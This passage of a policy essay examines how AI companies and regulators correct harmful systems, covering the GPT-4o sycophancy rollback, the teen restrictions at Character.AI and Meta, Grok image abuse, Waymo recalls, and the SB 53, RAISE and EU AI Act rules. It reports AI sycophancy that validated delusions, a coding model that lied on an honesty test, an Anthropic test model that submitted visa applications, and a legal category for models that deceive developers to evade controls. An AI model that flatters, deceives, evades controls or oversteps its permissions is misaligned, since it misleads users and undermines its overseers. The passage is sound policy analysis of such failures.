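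A promise to act after harm therefore can't replace safety thresholds that apply before release. It can still address dangers those thresholds missed, if the company requires less proof when the possible harm is harder to reverse. For suicide or serious violence, the company could turn a feature off after one credible report or near miss and investigate while it is off. All users would sometimes lose a harmless feature, but the company could restore it a few days later.

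Some users would suffer during those days. Bernstein acknowledges that adults in relationships with companion chatbots have been very distressed when an update changed a chatbot's personality. In Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), a webinar about her proposal, the law professor Sara Gerke attributed the backlash against new safeguards to addiction. That may be true of some users, but others may have lost something that helped them. In a study Bernstein cites, 3% of students using the companion app Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from a US technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would cut young people off from support that safe companions can provide at any hour.

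These are good reasons to choose a narrow correction and prepare for it. A company could stop accepting new users first, warn existing ones before it changes a chatbot's personality, and direct people in distress to human help. For customers in critical services, O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Bernstein answers the objection about distress by arguing that waiting makes it worse, because more people become attached to a product the longer it stays unchanged. If an update is encouraging users to harm themselves, a company that delays the correction to avoid distressing them will also leave more of them injured.

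## What have companies changed after their systems caused harm?

Companies have made most corrections so far without having made a binding promise to do so. Between April 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI all withdrew or restricted chatbot features after complaints from users, families or journalists. Waymo, by contrast, needs a state permit to run its driverless taxis and must report safety defects to a federal regulator.

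### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

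OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what happened next. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it made a partial fix by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

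Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It decided not to hold back the update over a few testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

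The users' approval was poor evidence because the fault was that the model's answers pleased users by agreeing with them. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to prefer such answers. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception had mainly tracked progress. The company committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if users liked the model in trials. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

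This commitment covers everyday behaviour, which the major safety frameworks mostly leave out, and it lets testers' judgment count even when it isn't quantified. But OpenAI didn't specify how serious the testers' doubts must be, or who weighs them against good results elsewhere. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the company has kept the promise, because customers never see the launches it blocks.

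The rollback removed the faulty version but probably not sycophancy itself, since OpenAI's staff had worried about it in GPT-4o before this update. The company admitted that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but it didn't establish that this had harmed anyone. The update lasted about five days, so it is also unlikely to explain by itself the cluster of reported delusions that Morrin and colleagues found in the middle of that year.

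The software developer Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which reminded him of a good engineering report on a service failure. Few companies have published such a candid account of a chatbot fault.

### Teenagers, people in distress and the state lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In October it reported that, by its own measure, a model update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65% to 80%. This before-and-after comparison of the model's answers is useful, but it doesn't show whether fewer users came to harm.

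OpenAI added more protections over the following year, including break reminders and stricter model behaviour for younger users. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

Lawsuits against OpenAI continued, with Florida suing in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of a report by the newsletter Platformer. The company also faced dozens of private suits. The states are suing under consumer protection law, an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta.

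The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, including mass shootings. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the company was "hurting kids" and lying about ChatGPT's safety.

These are allegations, and Moen noted in a review of the litigation that, by late October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. OpenAI's acknowledgment that one version of ChatGPT was far too agreeable supports a small part of the states' case. The company has not admitted that it made ChatGPT agreeable to exploit people, or that the chatbot caused anyone's death.

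OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were "industry-leading", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. Those protections are real changes, but listing them doesn't show that they work. Parental controls help only families that turn them on, and teenagers who hide their distress from their parents may also hide their accounts.

Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Even if a court required only the protections OpenAI already has, the company could no longer drop them when it chose.

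### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His family sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbots drew him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The same day, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

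A year later, Character.AI went much further. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November 2025. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators and advice from safety experts and parents. It had been asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

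That phrase concerns a different danger from the one Character.AI had tried to address in 2024. A filter can block a sexual message, but it does little for a child who spends every evening confiding in a chatbot. If the relationship itself is harmful, the remedy has to limit it. Character.AI took 13 months to move from filtering messages to limiting the relationship.

The ban depends on identifying users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that it raised questions about the company's planned age checks. If those checks are weak, the ban would mostly remove teenagers who are honest about their age.

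Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business would have to address child safety and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they were not yet opposing a sale but reserved the right to object later. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states are concerned that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

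A company's new owner may have no reason to keep a restriction that reduces the number of customers. Character.AI's users also have a more immediate worry, the sale of their chats. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be auctioned on 1 December and that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. The only disclosed bidder was a company set up a day before its selection.

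### Meta and xAI

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had permitted the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In October, Meta promised controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with its AI characters. Meta's general assistant would remain available to teenagers, with age-appropriate protections, according to Fortune (2025).

On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters. According to ClickOrlando's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), the suspension applied to users who had given a teenager's date of birth and to those whom Meta's software flagged as possibly lying about their age.

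Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* connects the pause with the reports of sexual conversations, but Meta gave an engineering reason. It was building a new generation of characters for adults and teenagers, and a spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* said the company didn't want to build parental controls twice. Both explanations could be true, because if Meta had no reason to worry about the old characters, it could have left them running until the new ones were ready.

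Meta's condition for ending the suspension has the same weakness. Meta said access would stop "until the updated experience is ready", with parental controls included. Parents therefore know which feature to expect, but the condition doesn't commit Meta to showing that the new characters behave better than the old ones.

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began using xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared nearly naked. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

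By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. When Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later, it still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people even when told that those people did not consent. Nobody needed to prove what had caused the harm, because Grok had made the images and users had posted them in public. This probably helps explain why xAI acted within weeks while the companion chatbot companies took months.

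### How Waymo's freeway rides stopped twice

Waymo's cars began driving into closed stretches of freeway in April 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes what the company did and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
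| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins reviewing these events, and restricts freeway driving until it has temporary measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until Waymo finds and addresses the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
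| 25 June | Freeway rides begin to resume |
| 29 June | All 3,871 affected cars that can drive themselves have the new software |

Waymo's committee imposed restrictions a day after the San Francisco incidents, and the more senior board took another three weeks to decide on a recall. Waymo could therefore contain the danger without waiting for the repair. But Waymo itself decided that the repair was good enough, and freeway rides resumed after 37 days.

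The problem came back, with 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A Waymo car also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway near San Francisco.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), although the DMV had no power to require that outside California.

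Two recalls of Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars followed on 19 November. One concerned closed lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, after a car following an officer's directions lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and had a collision.

### What a licence and a recall add

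After the freeway incidents, the DMV could stop the rides without showing that anyone had been hurt, because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. An AI company doesn't need a permit to offer a chatbot, so the states suing OpenAI have to persuade a judge before they can impose anything similar.

The licence also requires Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo made that judgment itself in June, but now the DMV will judge the evidence, and it has set no date for a decision.

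A recall adds a public record, in which the manufacturer has to describe the defect, count the affected vehicles, explain the remedy and set out how it reached its decision. NHTSA checks whether the report is complete. When Waymo recalled cars over a flooding problem earlier in the year and offered only temporary limits on where they could drive, NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy.

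The regulator can also re-examine a repair the company considers finished. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. By the time it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all the affected cars had the new software. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

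A similar reporting system for chatbots is technically feasible, but the defect would be harder to define. It is easier to agree on whether a car was in a closed lane than on whether a chatbot was being kind or encouraging a delusion.

Even under regulation, Waymo's remedy for construction zones appears to have failed within a year, and its remedy for school buses may have too. Outsiders know this because Waymo had to state what it had fixed and when. No comparable filing exists for judging whether Character.AI's age checks have failed.

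Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, the ban has increased the risk for some passengers, who now travel with a human driver instead. However, the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and cars with a low average crash rate can still endanger road crews if they fail to recognise traffic cones.

### Who made the companies act?

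| Case | Warning | Time until the company or regulator acted | What came before the action | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts, then users' complaints | Three days from the start of the rollout | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI removed the update, though probably not all sycophancy |
| ChatGPT parental controls | Lawsuit over a death | About five weeks | Litigation | Unclear, and the states are still suing |
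| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuit over a death | 13 months, after a weaker change on the first day | Litigation, press reports and regulators' questions | The states call the limits incomplete |
| Meta's suspension of AI characters | Press report on its internal rules | Five months until the announcement | Press reports, though Meta cited its product plans | Depends on Meta's age checks |
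| Grok's image editing | Altered images posted in public | About two weeks to the first limit | Press reports, then regulators | Reporters could still get such images |
| Waymo, May | Cars in closed lanes | One day | Waymo's own review | The problem recurred by October |
| Waymo, November | More cars in closed lanes | About six weeks | California's order | Waymo has no final remedy yet |

Waymo's response in May is the clearest case of a company acting on its own evidence. OpenAI's rollback is a mixed case, because the company was monitoring the update while users complained publicly. Both companies could see the fault in their own data within days and could respond quickly. Character.AI, by contrast, had to close its main feature to about a tenth of its users.

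In the other cases, companies made changes after publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator's involvement, but this doesn't prove that outside pressure caused the changes. OpenAI may already have been working on parental controls when the Raine family sued. The evidence is stronger for Character.AI, which named press reports and regulators' questions among its reasons.

None of the AI companies cited a pause clause in its safety framework to justify its decision. OpenAI came closest to citing a published standard when it noted that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. It made its promise to block launches over behaviour problems after the correction, and partly because of it. Waymo, by contrast, filed its recall reports under a federal regulation that applies whatever the company has promised.

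### The repairs that nobody hears about

These cases don't show how often AI companies correct problems without outside pressure. A company that notices a fault early and repairs it quietly has little reason to say so publicly, and may have legal reasons not to. Suppose a company finds 20 harmful faults, repairs 18 before anyone outside notices, and fixes the other two only after newspapers report them. Outsiders would see only those two and conclude that the company always waits for bad publicity.

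OpenAI's flattering update could easily have gone unreported. The company hadn't announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If staff had noticed the problem on the first evening and restored the old version overnight, most users would never have known. The published cases leave out problems fixed this quietly, which could make the industry look worse than it is, as well as harms nobody has noticed, which could make it look better.

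Waymo's filings describe a kind of repair that the public rarely hears about. On 6 November, the company finished updating how its cars respond to police hand signals, five days before California's order and almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The recall rules required Waymo to tell the public even though it had already fixed the problem. A chatbot company could include an equivalent repair in its next update without announcing it.

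## Who can enforce these commitments?

Waymo reports its defects because a federal regulation requires it to. Most promises to pause an AI system aren't backed by such a rule, so if a developer breaks one, someone outside the company needs legal grounds to challenge it. A customer, an investor or a government lawyer may have them. Laws in California, New York and the EU now make parts of safety frameworks binding, but only the EU's lets a regulator take a model off the market.

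### Promises that nobody enforced

The eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 give some idea of what happens without enforcement. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave a point for each question where the company's own publications showed that the answer was yes.

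The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, and Apple worst, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. This matters for pause commitments because a developer can't recall a stolen model.

The researchers scored companies using only material the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, but only one of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything. A company with excellent security scores zero for it if it doesn't disclose it, and there are good reasons not to disclose security practices. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. A company can also score too high, because a document describing a practice earns the point even if staff ignore it.

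The 53% is therefore closer to the share of promises an outsider could confirm than to the share companies kept. It also doesn't show whether the companies acted because they had promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they were kept, fit the kind of company making them, and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

### Suing over a broken promise

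American consumer law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue a company over a claim that would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something important to them. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The eight states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are relying on consumer protection laws.

Investors can sue over a false statement that affected the price they paid. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. If an important false statement appears in the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue without proving intent. Anthropic has been exposed to both kinds of claim since its shares began trading in November.

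Courts tend to reject cases based on vague statements of good intentions. In 2019, a federal appeals court threw out a suit against the insurer Cigna that relied on the company's general statements about its commitment to following the rules. But after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a federal judge in Texas let BP's investors pursue claims that the company had overstated how much of its business its safety management system covered. People could check BP's statements against what it had done.

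"We may pause deployment if serious harm is shown" is much more like Cigna's statements than BP's. A company that never pauses hasn't contradicted it. To win a case, someone would have to prove that the statement was based on a falsehood, for example by showing that the company had no means of pausing or that its executives had already decided never to pause. "We will pause" is easier to enforce, but breaking a promise isn't automatically fraud, and investors would usually need evidence that the company didn't intend to pause when it made the promise.

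A company's statements about the present are even easier to sue over. Suppose a listed developer announces that it has paused a model, and its shares rise, but it has kept selling the model to business customers. Anyone who bought shares because of the announcement and lost money when the truth came out would have a good case.

A policy on a company's website is seldom a contract, because readers give nothing in return for it and the terms of service usually let the company change the product. A large customer can negotiate a contract. A hospital, for example, could require its supplier to suspend a faulty feature within 24 hours of a credible report and to pay an agreed sum if it didn't. Only the hospital could enforce that clause. A stranger injured by the same model would probably have to sue for negligence. They could cite the developer's safety framework as evidence of the precautions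 the developer thought necessary, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Most of these cases begin after the harm and take years. Government lawyers can ask a judge to stop a deceptive practice sooner, but the federal officials who would do so may have conflicting loyalties. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A federal case against a company for breaking its promises to the White House would therefore come from an agency whose chairman is working with that company to carry out those promises.

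### What California and New York require

California removed some of this uncertainty by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would not cover a developer that matched the best models using less computing than that.

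The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require the company to stop when a model crosses one, so a framework without a pause clause could satisfy it.

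The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, and in two of them the harm is death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met the fourth definition, which lawyers could dispute.

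The honesty provision is broader. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by lying about a policy it had adopted voluntarily.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If retaliation was probably a factor in a dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

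The law's list of people to whom staff can safely report doesn't include outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says it did so over his communications with METR, one such evaluator. An employee in his position might get no help from this part of the law, although older California whistleblower rules may still apply.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Amendments had cut the figure from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

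New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can require further reporting, so New York may be able to tighten its rules without another law.

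The AI safety bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final law. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the rewrite removed this ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the rewrite also removed a requirement for outside audits.

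### What the EU can do

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk.

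Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to companies that haven't signed, and they have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer offers specific measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, so a company that promised the Commission a pause could be legally required to carry it out.

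| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff only | No section of its own | The EU's general whistleblower rules, which include contractors |
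| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office | European Commission |
| Power to halt a release | None in the law | None in the law | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If it broke its framework in California to avoid a week's delay, a $1 million fine would be trivial. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, which is enough to affect the decision.

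But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance. Companies that follow the Code send it a report on each model's risks around the time the model goes on sale, so officials would probably have to act after the launch. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model that a developer used only for its own research in California.

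### Following a policy you can rewrite

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. If the laboratory is running late and the developer releases the model anyway, it breaks California law. But the developer could delete the commitment before the release, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

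The company could publish its justification weeks after releasing the model. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject it. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model. A careful reader might notice that the summary didn't mention the laboratory, but customers would already be using the model by then.

Companies can also choose which promises the law will cover. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique from the watchdog group the Midas Project. Gallagher argues that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to satisfy SB 53, defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied. The obligation to pause that Anthropic dropped in February was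 in its voluntary RSP.

There is a case for letting companies rewrite their frameworks. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball thinks that prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. A developer that finds a flaw in its own test should also be able to replace the test without waiting for permission.

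A notice period would allow this and still close much of the gap. The law could require developers to publish any weakening of a framework 30 days before it took effect, and to apply the old text to models they had already begun testing. Developers could still make a rule stricter without notice. A company would then have trouble deleting a safeguard just because it was delaying a launch, although it could still weaken its policy between launches.

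### Did xAI break its own rule?

A company may not need to rewrite a rule if it can argue that the rule doesn't apply. According to Gallagher, xAI committed in its August 2025 framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether models make statements they know to be false when pressured to. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied in 71.9% of cases on the test.

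xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. There is something to this. MASK was designed around ordinary questions and answers, and a programmer who wants a bug fixed isn't asking for the model's opinions. A high score might reveal little about how the model behaves at work.

But a coding model can also lie about its work, for example by reporting that a program passed tests that were never run. A programmer who relied on that report could put broken software into a bank or a hospital. Gallagher argues that losing control is a greater danger with a model that acts for its user than with one that only talks. If xAI had thought MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it could have written the exception into its framework a week earlier and chosen another test.

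The 50% limit is precise and nobody disputed the score, but people still disagreed about whether xAI had complied because they disagreed about which models the limit covered. If the framework had applied the limit to "every model we make available to customers, whatever its purpose", xAI would have had to hold the model back or admit to breaking its own rule.

No one was responsible for settling the dispute. California's SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI alone decided to release the model. If the same thing happened today with a model the law covers, the state's attorney general could ask a court to decide what the framework meant. The company would risk a $1 million fine, but it could keep selling the model during the case.

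Two disputes from February 2026 raised similar questions. OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode and at first relied on tests of an earlier model. It later said it had done further safety tests.

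Companies may be tempted to decide that a rule doesn't apply whenever compliance is expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Legal penalties would discourage companies from breaking a rule, but they would also increase the pressure to find that it didn't apply. An enforceable pause clause therefore needs someone independent to interpret it.

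### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

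The accord asks for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should check the same controls independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive reports from the other three layers.

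Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. It does allow that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate corrections. But Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules. The task force's first incident involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

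The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
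| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and they only aim to hold the board meeting. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company met standards that were far too low.

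The accord gives no one, including auditors and the board committee, the power to block a release. An auditor who finds that a company's monitoring has failed reports it to the committee, which should make sure that someone fixes the fault. The government can't block a release either. In June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day review of new models, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave officials no authority to approve or stop a launch.

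The administration can still pressure companies informally, because companies want government contracts and friendly treatment. An executive might well delay a model after a call from the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force. This could work quickly, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether the director had called about safety or something else.

### Evaluators who can look but not stop

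An embedded evaluator stays at the company, unlike an auditor, who usually checks the controls and leaves. Amodei's September essay made embedded evaluators the first of three steps, ahead of government limits on the pace of AI and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

An embedded evaluator with constant access to a company's records could notice things that an annual audit would miss. Suppose a company reports that it has restricted a new model to 50 safety researchers, but an evaluator reading the access records sees that 400 engineers are using it. She can raise this with the safety officer that afternoon and go to the board if the officer doesn't act. Executives who know that she can see the records are also less likely to allow the extra access in the first place.

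An adviser's influence depends on what she may do after the company ignores her. If her contract lets her publish her conclusions, the company has to consider the embarrassment of a public dispute. If she needs the company's permission to publish, it can accept her advice when convenient and otherwise keep that advice private. She could resign in protest, but people outside the company might not learn why.

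The right to publish would also help officials use their legal powers. An evaluator's report that a company had ignored its own framework would be strong evidence for an attorney general, who otherwise has to rely on leaks and the company's account. An EU regulator could use the report as grounds for examining a model.

Embedded evaluators may be less safe speaking out than the employees they work with. SB 53 protects certain employees, but contractors lost that protection during drafting, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An evaluator who has an employee's access without that protection has to trust the company not to end the arrangement. The simplest remedy would be a contract that guarantees access for a fixed term, lets the evaluator report to the board and the authorities without permission, and requires the company to publish its reasons if it ends the contract early.

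Evaluators without a veto have some advantages. A company can be open with them because they can't stop its products. They can also report a doubt early, whereas someone whose objection would automatically halt a launch might wait until she was certain. They are much less useful when a company understands the evidence and still wants to go ahead.

### Proposals for an outside veto

Legislators have tried to give authorities outside the companies the power to stop releases. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and let the attorney general seek a court order. The governor vetoed it. New York's legislature also voted for a ban on dangerous releases in the original RAISE Act, but neither state ended up with one.

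Amodei now wants federal legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He calls this an early outline. The first three would legally require things that some companies already do. The last two would need someone outside the companies to set and enforce limits.

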